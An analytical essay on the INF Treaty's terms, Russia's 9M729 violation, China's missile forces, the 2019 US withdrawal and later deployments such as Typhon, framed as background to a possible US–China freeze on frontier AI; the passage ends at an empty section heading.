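# The end of the INF Treaty, China's refusal to join arms control, and what a US–China freeze on AI would ask of the side that is behind

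## What the INF Treaty banned and why China was outside it

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and never to have such missiles again. They finished destroying them by the middle of 1991. Russia took over the Soviet obligations when the Soviet Union broke up. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States completed its withdrawal after accusing Russia of fielding a forbidden missile. China had missiles of the same kind throughout those three decades, and no treaty limited them.

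### What the two countries gave up

The ban covered ballistic missiles, which burn their engines early and then coast in an arc, and cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small unmanned aircraft. Despite the word "nuclear" in the treaty's name, the ban applied to missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, and it left out missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. That exemption suited the United States, which had a significant lead in long-range naval cruise missiles, as Ron Huisken of the Australian National University notes in *Globalising the INF Treaty* (2008).

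The treaty also required both countries to eliminate the launchers for the banned missiles. A launcher is the fixed or mobile equipment that fires a missile, often a heavy vehicle that also carries and raises it. One launcher may serve several missiles. At Greenham Common in England, for example, the Americans declared 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers. If either country had tested a type of launcher with a banned missile, every launcher of that type was banned. The treaty defined the range of a new ballistic missile as the longest distance flown in tests, and that of a cruise missile as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. Each side could still test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, provided the launcher was used only for tests. This exception later figured in the dispute over Russia's missile.

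The shorter-range missiles (500 to 1,000 km) had to be eliminated within 18 months and the rest within three years. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, a history of the talks with the treaty's full text, the two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles, the last of them in May 1991. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 were American. Each American missile carried one warhead, while 654 of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s, mobile ballistic missiles with three warheads each. Neither side had to destroy the warheads. Huisken suspects that Moscow accepted such an unequal deal largely because Gorbachev had decided to stop trying to match the West militarily.

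The treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union verify each other's compliance through data exchanges, inspections and monitoring. Each government told the other how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were, and updated the figures every six months. In 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites to check the figures. Inspectors also watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to bases after they had closed. For 13 years each side could also demand inspections at short notice, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. American monitors could keep a permanent watch on the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet monitors could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

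The inspections stopped in 2001. Washington and Moscow let them lapse without a replacement, which left satellites and other national intelligence as the main way to detect cheating (Lanoszka, 2019, *The INF Treaty*).

The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had put its "supreme interests" in jeopardy. The departing state had to give six months' notice and say what the events were, but it alone judged whether they justified leaving. In the United States, the president could give notice without the approval of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service.

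### Why only Washington and Moscow were bound

The treaty grew out of a dispute over missiles in Europe. In the second half of the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing old missiles with the SS-20, which was more accurate and much harder to find. It could hit nearly every European member of NATO, the American-led alliance, and NATO had nothing in Western Europe that could strike Moscow in return. In December 1979 the allies agreed on a two-track plan, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States would place 572 missiles in Western Europe starting in 1983, and in the meantime try to negotiate limits with Moscow.

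Washington insisted that any agreement be strictly bilateral to protect Britain and France, which had nuclear forces of their own. Moscow proposed a limit that counted British and French weapons on the Western side. The argument came back in 1987 over 72 Pershing IA missiles that belonged to West Germany but carried American-owned warheads. Washington again refused to bring a third country's missiles into the treaty. Chancellor Helmut Kohl then announced, in a unilateral declaration that was not legally part of the treaty, that West Germany would scrap the missiles if the two superpowers scrapped theirs. China's absence therefore looks more like a by-product of an American demand made for the sake of American allies than the result of any decision about China.

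The United States and the Soviet Union also had little reason to include other states. *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019) cites assessments from the late 1980s and early 1990s which found that only eight states could build missiles with ranges above 300 km on their own or with limited foreign help. Two of the eight, India and North Korea, had not yet deployed any of intermediate range. In 2007, Christina Rocca, an American delegate, told a UN committee that other states did have such missiles during the Cold War, but that the threat from them had received little attention (*Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty Grows ‘Quantitatively and Qualitatively’ Each Day*, 2007).

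China was one of those other states. Its nuclear arsenal was a small fraction of either superpower's, but it already made intermediate-range ballistic missiles and sold one type, the DF-3, to Saudi Arabia in 1987, the year of the treaty. Over the years, China built several types to reach targets in the Soviet Union, India and Japan. In 1999, US Air Force intelligence listed five countries that were pursuing intermediate-range missiles, and of these only China had home-built ones in service.

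China also gained from the treaty without signing it or giving up anything in exchange. SS-20s in the eastern Soviet Union could reach most of Asia. The ban was worldwide, so Moscow had to scrap those missiles along with the ones that faced Europe.

### The 2007 attempt to open the ban to everyone

By the mid-2000s Russia had come to dislike the treaty, because other countries on or near its borders were building the missiles it had given up. Vladimir Putin complained at a conference in Munich in February 2007 that only Russia and the United States were bound by this restriction, and he named North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel among the countries that had such missiles. He did not name China in that passage, but Russian officials may have been franker in private. Lanoszka writes that Sergei Ivanov, then Russia's defence minister, purportedly told his American counterpart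 that Russia wanted missiles "to counter Iran, Pakistan, and China".

Russia asked whether the United States would agree to end the treaty jointly. The United States refused, and the two governments instead invited all other countries to join them. The UN circulated their appeal, the *Joint United States-Russian Statement* (2007) on the INF Treaty. It called on "all interested countries" to discuss giving up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and destroying any they had. It included no deadline, no inspection scheme and no offer of anything in return.

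In February 2008 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took the idea to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He brought an outline of a binding agreement, which the Acronym Institute's *Draft Text on eliminating intermediate and shorter range missiles, proposed by Russia* (2008) describes as "open for broad international accession". The conference had 65 members and acted only by consensus, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Pushes Pacts as U.S. Kills Satellite* rated the chances of any work on the proposal as slim. According to a summary of Lavrov's speech in the Acronym Institute's archive, an "overwhelming majority of states" had backed the idea at the United Nations, but that is Moscow's own count, and countries without such missiles would have given up nothing by expressing general approval.

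That month, China joined Russia in presenting a draft treaty against weapons in space (UN Geneva, 2009), but Russia presented the missile proposal alone. Beijing was evidently willing to propose some kinds of arms control. Lavrov returned in March 2009 and asked again for a detailed discussion of the missile ban, but nothing came of it. Anderson and Nelson write that China and other states with these missiles were either uninterested in scrapping weapons they considered important to their security or flatly opposed to it.

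A worldwide ban would have required nothing more of its two sponsors, which had already destroyed their missiles. Huisken listed what other countries would have had to give up: India its Agni missiles, Pakistan its Shaheen and Ghauri, Israel its Jericho, and China four types of ballistic missile and a new land-attack cruise missile. Countries with intercontinental missiles, which fly further than 5,500 km, would have kept them. Huisken expected other governments to denounce this as one more regime of haves and have-nots on top of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. Some might have agreed on condition that the great powers scrap their intercontinental missiles too. He thought diplomatic effort would be better directed at stopping the spread of nuclear warheads, because long-range missiles make little sense for most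 countries without them.

That last premise has not held up well for China. In 2015 China unveiled the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and was promoted by Chinese state media as a weapon against aircraft carriers. If anything, Huisken's list understated what Beijing would have had to give up under a ban.

### Warheads, ceilings and freezes

The INF Treaty counted missiles and launchers. Agreements on longer-range weapons have also counted warheads, and here it is easy to mix up two numbers. A country's stockpile is all the warheads available to its military, including those in storage. Its deployed warheads are only the ones on missiles or at bomber bases. New START, the US–Russian treaty that limited deployed long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, allowed each country:

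- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers in all, whether deployed or not.

New START put no limit on warheads in storage, so each country's stockpile could be far larger than the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads the treaty allowed. China was not a party to that treaty either.

These three numbers were common ceilings, meaning that one limit applied to all parties and a party below it could still grow. A freeze is an agreement to stop increasing, and it preserves existing differences unless its terms say otherwise. Suppose one state has 1,000 missiles and another has 100. A freeze keeps the ratio at ten to one while it lasts. A common ceiling of 1,000 stops only the larger state, since the smaller one may build 900 more. A total ban brings both to zero, so the larger state has to destroy ten times as many missiles.

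The INF negotiators tried most of these. The Soviet Union first proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft for each side, with British and French forces counted against the West. In 1985 it made a conditional offer to freeze its missiles in Asia. At Reykjavik in 1986 the two leaders agreed on a ceiling of 100 warheads each worldwide, with none in Europe, and the following year they settled on zero.

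The United States was behind in this class of missile when formal talks began in 1981. It proposed a total ban in the first weeks, when the Soviet Union had hundreds of these missiles and the American ones were still two years from deployment. Moscow refused, and agreed to a ban only in 1987, after the United States had deployed its missiles in Europe. If Huisken is right about Gorbachev, the deployments were only part of the reason. So the side that was behind was willing to accept a limit, provided it made the two sides equal.

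In 2007, China was ahead of both sponsors of the proposed ban in ground-launched missiles of this range, since they had none, but it was far behind them in nuclear weapons overall. The ban would have removed China's advantage without limiting the weapons in which it was behind. Whether a weaker state accepts a limit seems to depend a good deal on what the limit covers and whether it lets that state catch up.

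People now ask this about artificial intelligence because some people who think frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) is advancing too fast want the United States and China to agree to a freeze. China is behind in frontier AI, so it would have to weigh the safety a freeze might bring against the risk of staying behind.

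## Why the United States left, and how much China counted

The official US reason for leaving the INF Treaty was that Russia had built and fielded a banned missile, the 9M729. Many supporters of withdrawal cared at least as much about China. John Bolton, who was national security adviser when Donald Trump announced the decision in 2018, had called in 2011 for changing or scrapping the treaty because of China, Iran and North Korea. That was three years before Washington publicly accused Russia of cheating.

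### The 9M729

The 9M729 is a ground-launched cruise missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The most detailed American account of it came late in the dispute, in a November 2018 press briefing by Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence. Coats said Russia probably began developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s, started test flights late in that decade and finished them by 2015 (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*).

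Coats said that Russia had disguised the tests by using the treaty's exception for testing sea- and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher and kept those flights below 500 km. Seen separately, the long flights might have passed for tests of a naval missile and the short ones for tests of a legal short-range missile. Together, they gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance from a vehicle. Keeping the mobile flights short did not make the missile legal, because the treaty's limits applied to a cruise missile's full range.

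American officials raised the matter with Moscow from 2013, and in 2014 the State Department included the charge in its yearly report on arms control compliance. In November 2016 the two governments discussed it in the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's body for such disputes, but the Congressional Research Service records no progress there. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, the second-ranking US military officer, told a House committee that Russia had deployed the missile (PBS, *Russia deployed banned missile, U.S. general says*). By January 2019 Western officials counted four battalions with nearly 100 missiles in total. *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (Chin, 2019) reports that Washington put the missile's maximum range at 2,500 km and that Russia rejected this figure.

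Russia changed its account once, after the United States first publicly named the missile. Christopher Ford of the National Security Council gave the missile's Russian designation in a speech on 29 November 2017, as CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports. Until then, Coats said, Russia had denied any wrongdoing and asked for more information, which he took as an attempt to learn how the Americans had detected the tests. After the speech, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed and said that its range was legal. Coats added that Moscow had still not answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

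Russia also accused the United States of three violations of its own, which The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) lists:

- armed drones, which Russia counted as ground-launched cruise missiles;
- the ballistic missiles that the United States fired as targets in missile defence tests;
- land-based Mk41 launchers, built to fire missile defence interceptors in eastern Europe.

The Mk41 charge is the easiest to take seriously, because American warships fire cruise missiles from the same launcher. The drone charge went back furthest. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the United States had been in breach since it began testing such drones in 1999. Washington rejected all three charges, and even a valid charge would not have made the 9M729 legal.

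A weakness of the American case was that outsiders could check little of it. Coats's statement gave no test dates, exact distances or images. The best outside support for the charge is that NATO governments accepted it even though many of them badly wanted the treaty to survive. Those governments had presumably seen more of the intelligence than the public had. On 4 December 2018 the alliance's foreign ministers declared that Russia had developed and fielded the 9M729, and they supported the American finding of a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend a treaty (UK government, *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement*). It was the first time they had said so collectively, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short* (2018). NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply* (2019) repeated the charge on the day Washington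 announced that it would leave.

### China's missiles and Admiral Harris's testimony

Supporters of withdrawal most often quoted a figure from Harry Harris, the admiral who led US forces in the Pacific. In *Statement of Admiral Harry B. Harris Jr*, Harris (2017) told the Senate that China's Rocket Force had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, the largest and most diverse missile force in the world. He said about 95% of them would have violated the INF Treaty if China had been a party, which comes to at least 1,900 missiles. At the hearing, on 27 April 2017, he gave the share as "over 90 percent". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump to Withdraw the United States* (2019), says only that China had more than 1,000 missiles of INF range, and gives the same figure for Iran.

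These totals fit together, but they are rough, and neither Harris nor the White House broke them down by type and range. Harris named two anti-carrier missiles that worried him, the DF-21 and the DF-26. He also wrote that China aimed large numbers of missiles at Taiwan and could hit targets as far away as Guam, an American island with major military bases. The argument about American forces depends a good deal on how many of the 1,900 could reach Guam rather than little beyond Taiwan. The totals count missiles, not launchers, so China probably could not have fired anything like 1,900 at once.

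The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Pacific Command* (2017) includes an exchange between Harris and Senator Tom Cotton that both sides of the later debate could have used. Cotton asked how many missiles of this range Harris had, and because of the treaty he had none. Harris said the United States could not legitimately criticise China for building weapons banned by a treaty China had never signed. But he found the limits on American land-based missiles "problematic", given what China and others were building.

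Cotton then asked whether the United States should renegotiate the treaty, withdraw from it or declare Russia in material breach. Harris, the commander with the most to gain from new missiles in Asia, said he would never advocate leaving unilaterally, because the treaty limited nuclear weapons, but he wanted to look at renegotiation. When Cotton pressed him, he agreed that the United States could not go on as the only country that refused to build such missiles. A year later, as the Washington Free Beacon's *PACOM Chief* reports, he complained to the same committee that the United States had no ground-based weapon that could threaten China.

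*It's Time to Make a New Deal* (2018) argued for renegotiating the treaty so that it no longer restricted American missiles in Asia. This would presumably have needed Russia's consent, and Russia was already violating the existing treaty. The article also describes pressure from Congress, which had passed a law requiring the president to determine whether the treaty's ban still bound the United States.

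### Bolton's case for leaving

Bolton valued the treaty less than Harris did. In August 2011, when he was out of government, he and Paula DeSutter, another former official, published an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* titled *A Cold War Missile Treaty That's Doing Us Harm*. They granted that the treaty had worked and that Washington and Moscow had settled their disputes over Soviet compliance, but objected that the threats now came from China, Iran and North Korea, which the treaty did not bind. They thought Russia and the United States shared an interest in getting free of it, and their argument did not depend on Russia having cheated.

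By 2014, the American charge that Russia had violated the treaty had given Bolton a second argument. He and John Yoo, a lawyer who had also served under George W. Bush, wrote in an op-ed that Russia's violations gave the United States "the opportunity to discard obsolete, Cold War-era limits on its own arsenal". The quotation is taken from Cirincione's (2014) attack on the op-ed, *Why John Bolton’s Dangerous Call to Nuclear Arms Makes No Sense*. Cirincione thought the two men wanted new nuclear missiles in Europe, but in a passage he quotes, they say that NATO could counter Russian missiles there with air- and sea-based weapons. If so, new land-based missiles were needed mainly outside Europe, and the Congressional Research Service says that Bolton and Yoo had China's deployments in mind as well as Russia's.

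### From the announcement to the exit

In December 2017, before Bolton joined the administration, the State Department announced a strategy of diplomatic, economic and military pressure to bring Russia back into compliance. The military part included research on an American missile, for which Congress approved $48 million in September 2018. The research was legal so long as nobody tested or built the missile.

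Trump announced the withdrawal to reporters at an airport in Nevada on 20 October 2018. In his first answer he mentioned only Russia, which he said had violated the agreement for many years (Trump, 2018, *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters in Elko, Nevada*). He mentioned China a few minutes later, when a reporter asked whether he meant to develop the banned weapons. He said the United States would have to develop them unless Russia and China both came forward and everyone agreed not to. Two days later he said he would build up the American nuclear arsenal to put pressure on both countries (Mason and Brice, 2018, *Trump threatens to build up U.S. nuclear arsenal against China, Russia*).

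Bolton was in Moscow that week and told Vladimir Putin that the United States now faced missiles of this class from both Russia and China, according to a paper from the University of Washington (2018). At a press conference on 23 October he called the treaty "outmoded, being violated, and being ignored by other countries" (Reif, 2018, *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*). He also compared the decision with Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The comparison suggests that Russia's violation was not the only reason for leaving, since Bush had left that treaty to build missile defences and had not accused Russia of breaking it.

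Allied governments were unhappy. Germany's foreign minister warned of many negative consequences, and Japan's chief cabinet secretary called a withdrawal undesirable, although new American missiles in Asia were supposed to help protect Japan. Beijing opposed the withdrawal too.

From December the official case for leaving narrowed to Russia. On 4 December Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Allies led by Germany had pressed him for one last attempt at diplomacy, according to Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018), and the White House later said that Trump had allowed the delay after consulting Chancellor Angela Merkel. Pompeo said that only Russia could save the treaty, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pompeo*. He asked nothing of Beijing, though he did say that the United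 States had no reason to go on ceding a "crucial military advantage" to rival powers, a remark that Shephard Media's *US gives Russia 60 days to comply with nuclear treaty* connects with the lack of any limits on China.

Russia did not change its position during the 60 days. Trump announced in *Statement from the President Regarding the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* on 1 February 2019 that the United States would suspend its obligations the next day and leave in six months unless Russia destroyed its banned missiles and launchers. The statement does not mention China. Pompeo gave the same reason when he announced the withdrawal, according to the American Society of International Law. Only the White House fact sheet mentions China, in a line that begins "In addition" and follows the paragraphs on Russia. Russia also suspended the treaty within days but did not destroy the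 missiles, and the six months ended on 2 August 2019.

Washington could have cited China as a reason to withdraw, since 1,900 Chinese missiles arguably qualified as "extraordinary events" under the treaty's withdrawal clause. It probably left China out because Russia's breach was the ground that NATO would support. European governments had mostly objected to the withdrawal in October, but by February the alliance was blaming Russia.

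### Whether the United States needed missiles on land

Supporters of withdrawal argued that missiles on trucks were worth having because they were cheaper and harder to destroy than missiles on ships or aircraft. Coats gave this argument some support when he described Russia's truck-based missiles as relatively low-cost and survivable, and noted that they let Russia strike without using up its sea-launched cruise missiles. American missiles on trucks would have the same advantages. China had already shown what a large land-based missile force could do, and Foreign Affairs' *Good Riddance to the INF Treaty* (2019) urged Washington to copy it.

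Critics answered that the United States already had what it needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) pointed out that American ships and aircraft carried intermediate-range cruise missiles. If the United States ever needed ballistic missiles of that range, it could put them at sea too, where they would be much less vulnerable than on land. The American Interest's *Trump Trashes Another Treaty* (2018) made a similar point about Asia, which the United States defends mainly from sea and air.

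The supporters reply that those aircraft and ships depend on bases. The National Interest's *China's Missile Forces Are Growing* (2014) warned that Chinese missiles could hit the air bases and carriers that American forces use in East Asia. If China destroyed the runways, air-launched missiles would be of little use. Submarines would survive better, but a submarine costs far more than a truck-mounted launcher, carries a limited number of missiles and must return to port to reload. This seems to me the strongest argument for land-based missiles, but it applies only in Asia.

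Some supporters of leaving the treaty thought the case for it was weaker in Europe. In an October 2018 article in The Washington Post (2018), one of them conceded that the Russian threat alone would not be a compelling reason to withdraw. He thought the United States could defend Europe with better aircraft, sea-launched missiles and air defences instead of the banned missiles, and that staying in the treaty drew attention to Russia's bad faith.

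The critics had a stronger argument about where to base the missiles. Ground-launched missiles with these ranges had to be on the territory of allies near Russia or China, and Reif found in November 2018 that no country had offered to take them. Most of NATO's European members, above all Germany, did not want them, according to another analysis from the Carnegie Endowment. A bill in Congress, described by War on the Rocks, would have required the Pentagon to name a willing host, show what military need the missiles would meet, and compare them with sea- and air-launched ones.

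Supporters could answer that the new missiles would carry conventional warheads, as the White House said, whereas the protests of the 1980s were against nuclear ones. They could also point to Guam, where the United States could put missiles without an ally's consent. But Guam is so far from China that only the longer-range missiles would be useful there, and it was already a target. An ally might also change its mind as its fear of China grew, and the Philippines has since accepted an American missile battery. But when Washington left the treaty in 2019, it could only hope for this, since no ally had yet agreed to host the missiles.

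Critics also said that leaving would free Russia from the treaty's limits. Stephen Rademaker, a former Bush administration official quoted by the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee in 2014 that Russia might welcome an American exit. He said it would be a mistake to respond in a way that Russia would see as a reward, and that Russia alone should bear the political consequences of ending the treaty. Russia also had missiles in the field, while the Carnegie Endowment estimated that the United States would need two to three years to develop its own.

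The American Foreign Policy Council's *How to Rebalance US Global Security Cheaply* replied that there was no treaty left to save if Russia would not obey it. This is only partly right. Under the treaty, Russia had fielded one banned type of missile in fairly small numbers while denying that it was banned. Outside the treaty, it could openly build as many as it liked and add intermediate-range ballistic missiles. Still, the 60-day delay partly addressed Rademaker's worry about blame, since at the end of it NATO told Russia that the treaty's survival was up to Moscow.

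The United States could also have punished Russia without leaving the treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) suggested that NATO defend key ports and airfields against cruise missiles, or station American bombers with conventional air-launched missiles in Europe, and offer to reverse these steps if Russia complied. These steps were all legal and some would have hurt Russia, but none would have done anything about China.

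### Would Russia's breach have been enough?

Without China, the United States probably would not have left the treaty in 2019. It had stayed in for more than four years after accusing Russia of breaking it, first under Barack Obama and then under Trump, whose administration chose in December 2017 to pressure Russia rather than withdraw. By October 2018 Russia had fielded more missiles, but its conduct had not otherwise changed much. The clearest change was Bolton's arrival in Washington. He had wanted to change or scrap the treaty since before the dispute began, and Reif describes a quick decision that showed his influence. Even supporters of leaving accepted that the United States could defend Europe without the banned missiles. Without China, they would have had a grievance against Russia but little use for the missiles that leaving would allow.

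However, a later president might well have left the treaty over Russia's breach alone. The White House counted more than 30 meetings with Russia over nearly six years, all without result. The American Interest, which opposed Trump's decision, accepted that any president would have had to respond to Russia somehow.

China's missiles alone would not have led the United States to leave either. It had stayed in the treaty despite them since 1987, and Harris, whose forces faced them, opposed leaving unilaterally. Without Russia's breach, Washington would also have had to persuade NATO to give up a treaty that both parties were obeying. On this reading, the breach made it possible for Washington to leave, and China was a large part of why it wanted to.

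The two grounds were also partly connected, because Russia had its own worries about China. The Carnegie Endowment took Moscow's earlier campaign for a worldwide ban as a sign that Chinese missiles were a major factor in Russia's discontent with the treaty. Coats, however, thought Russia had designed the new missiles to hit targets in Europe. If the Carnegie Endowment is right, China's missiles may have been part of the reason both parties left the treaty.

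Much of this account rests on timing and on what officials said in public. Records of the White House discussions between April and October 2018 would show how Trump and his advisers weighed Russia against China. Reif could not establish whether Washington had ever offered Moscow a specific compromise, such as a joint inspection of the 9M729, so it is hard to tell how seriously the administration tried to save the treaty. It is also unclear whether Washington would have kept to its ultimatum, under which it would have stayed in the treaty if Russia had scrapped the missiles within 60 days. Staying in would have left the United States with no land-based missiles in the treaty's range to match China's.

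## Whether leaving the treaty gave Washington leverage

Some supporters of withdrawal hoped that if the United States built the missiles the INF Treaty had banned, Russia and China would accept limits under a better treaty in order to get rid of them. PISM's *China’s Approach to the INF Treaty and the Development of Intermediate-Range Missiles* (2019), published by a Polish research institute three months before the American exit, records the argument that the threat of new missiles could press Russia to honour the treaty and China to join it. There was a precedent from between 1983 and 1987, when the United States put missiles into Europe and then traded them away.

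### How the trade worked in the 1980s

West Germany did the most to bring about NATO's two-track plan of December 1979, to deploy American missiles and negotiate at the same time. In late 1977 its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that the SS-20 was adding to a Soviet advantage in Europe just as the superpowers were agreeing on parity in long-range weapons. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, write that Washington did not find the SS-20 particularly threatening and had no similar missile planned. The US Army therefore extended the range of its Pershing ballistic missile from about 800 km to 1,800 km, and the Air Force put the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile on a truck. West Germany was to have all 108 of the new Pershing IIs. It refused to be the only host, so other allies agreed to take cruise missiles, of which 464 were planned.

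The communiqué announcing the plan, NATO (1979), called the commitment to deploy a "foundation for the pursuit of serious negotiations". It also said NATO would review how many missiles it needed in light of what the talks achieved, so Moscow knew from the start that it could bargain the number down.

Moscow at first refused to talk. The Press' *Soviets reaffirm stand* (1979) quotes a Soviet spokesman, Leonid Zamyatin, saying that NATO had destroyed the basis for negotiations. The Soviet position had changed by July 1980, according to a chronology from the US Department of Defense. Formal talks opened in November 1981 but achieved little for two years. Bohlen and colleagues report that most analysts thought the Soviets were waiting for protesters in the host countries to stop the deployment. In mid-1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, privately suggested to his Soviet counterpart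 that each side have 75 launchers in Europe and that the United States give up the Pershing II. The proposal had little support in Washington and none in Moscow.

The West German parliament approved the Pershing IIs on 22 November 1983. American missiles began arriving the next day and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. No talks took place in 1984, while the deployments continued and the protests weakened. The Soviets returned to the talks in March 1985. That October Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons, and over the next two years he gave up the other Soviet conditions one by one. The two sides signed the treaty four years after the first missiles arrived and eight years after NATO's decision.

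It is hard to settle how much of this was due to the missiles. Bohlen and colleagues doubt that the talks would have turned out as they did without the missiles, but they also think the outcome might have been entirely different if one of Gorbachev's predecessors had lived longer. Probably both the missiles and Gorbachev were needed, since the missiles gave Moscow a reason to make concessions in return for their removal and Gorbachev was willing to make them.

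The Soviets objected more to the Pershing II than to cruise missiles. In 1985 they suggested that the United States might keep 100 to 120 cruise missiles in Europe for a limited time, and in 1986 they hinted at an equal limit of 100 warheads there, provided that none of the American ones were on Pershing IIs. They seem to have feared that a Pershing II could reach Moscow and kill the Soviet leadership with very little warning, whereas a cruise missile flies only about as fast as an airliner.

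### What the United States has fielded since August 2019

The Pentagon tested a ground-launched Tomahawk on 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, and a ballistic missile in December. Both flew more than 500 km. Typhon, the system the Army later deployed, uses missiles the Navy already had. It fires Tomahawks at targets on land up to about 1,600 km away, and SM-6 missiles at aircraft and ships a few hundred kilometres away. The Army received its first battery in late 2022, according to Centrum.cz's *MRC Typhon* (2026). It plans five in all, each with four launchers.

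The US Army first deployed Typhon abroad in 2024, to the Philippines. In October 2026, an American general said it had been there for more than 30 consecutive months at Manila's request (Military Times, *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China*, 2026). It was fired there for the first time in May 2026 and hit a target nearly 640 km away. *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm* (Gomez, 2026) reported that more launchers would follow.

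Japan has moved more slowly. A Typhon arrived in August 2025 for an exercise and left in November. Another came in June 2026 to an air base on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, and moved to Okinawa in October for storage. American officials told Tokyo the arrangement was not meant to be permanent but gave no end date. The two militaries did not say how many launchers they had brought to Kyushu, according to The Insider's *Russia demands removal of of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026). Japan also has its own new missile, the Type-25, which has a range of about 1,000 km and entered service in March 2026 (Global Times' *US-Japan ‘Keen Sword 27’ drills to begin amid protests in Japan* (2026)).

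The plan fell through in Europe. In July 2024 Joe Biden and Chancellor Olaf Scholz agreed that an American battalion would bring Tomahawks, SM-6s and a new hypersonic missile called Dark Eagle to Germany in 2026. The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026) reports that Donald Trump's administration cancelled the deployment in May 2026 after Trump quarrelled with Scholz's successor, Friedrich Merz, over the war in Iran. Merz said that the United States did not have enough of the missiles to spare, according to Newsit's *Διχογνωμία στη Γερμανία για την ανάπτυξη πυραύλων Tomahawk* (2026). A third reason may have been that Pentagon officials worried about provoking Russia, according to a media report relayed in ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026).

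Germany had asked to buy Typhon launchers in July 2025 and had not announced an answer when the deployment was cancelled (Defense News' *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026)). Two months later, Germany said it would buy Tomahawks and station them on its own soil (Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026)).

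### How Russia and China responded

After the treaty ended, Russia said it would not deploy missiles of this range unless the United States did so first. NATO gave this moratorium little credit because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Moscow formally dropped the moratorium in August 2025, citing the Typhons in Asia as one of its reasons. But it had already fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, so Typhon looks more like an excuse than a cause. In September 2026 Russia sent Tokyo a formal protest and demanded that the launchers leave Japan, regardless of the terms of their deployment.

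China has protested at each step. *China bristles at US Army's Typhon missile launcher in Japan* (Chavez, 2025) notes that China objected to the first Typhon in Japan a few weeks after parading its own nuclear and hypersonic missiles in Beijing. When the launchers went to Okinawa, *US Typhon turns Okinawa into missile outpost*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this effectively a permanent deployment and said countermeasures were bound to follow.

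China's missile production is better evidence than its protests. In 2019 PISM counted about 1,200 Chinese ballistic missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 km, up to 250 DF-21s (1,750 km), perhaps 300 cruise missiles (1,500 km) and only 30 to 36 DF-26s (4,000 km). On these figures, hardly any of the roughly 1,900 missiles that Admiral Harris had complained about could reach Guam. By 2023 the Pentagon's annual report on China's military put the number of missiles in the DF-26's class at about 500. Analysts count missiles differently, but this is a very large increase.

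Zhao (2018) predicted something like this in *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*. Writing from a Beijing-based research centre just after Trump's announcement, he expected China to answer new American missiles with more of its own, because it had more at stake near its coast and was confident of winning a long competition there. The timing only partly supports him. China built most of those DF-26s before the first Typhon reached Asia, so the launchers themselves cannot have caused the buildup, though China's expectation of them may have contributed. Either way, the end of the treaty did not make Beijing hold back.

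### Why nobody has offered a trade

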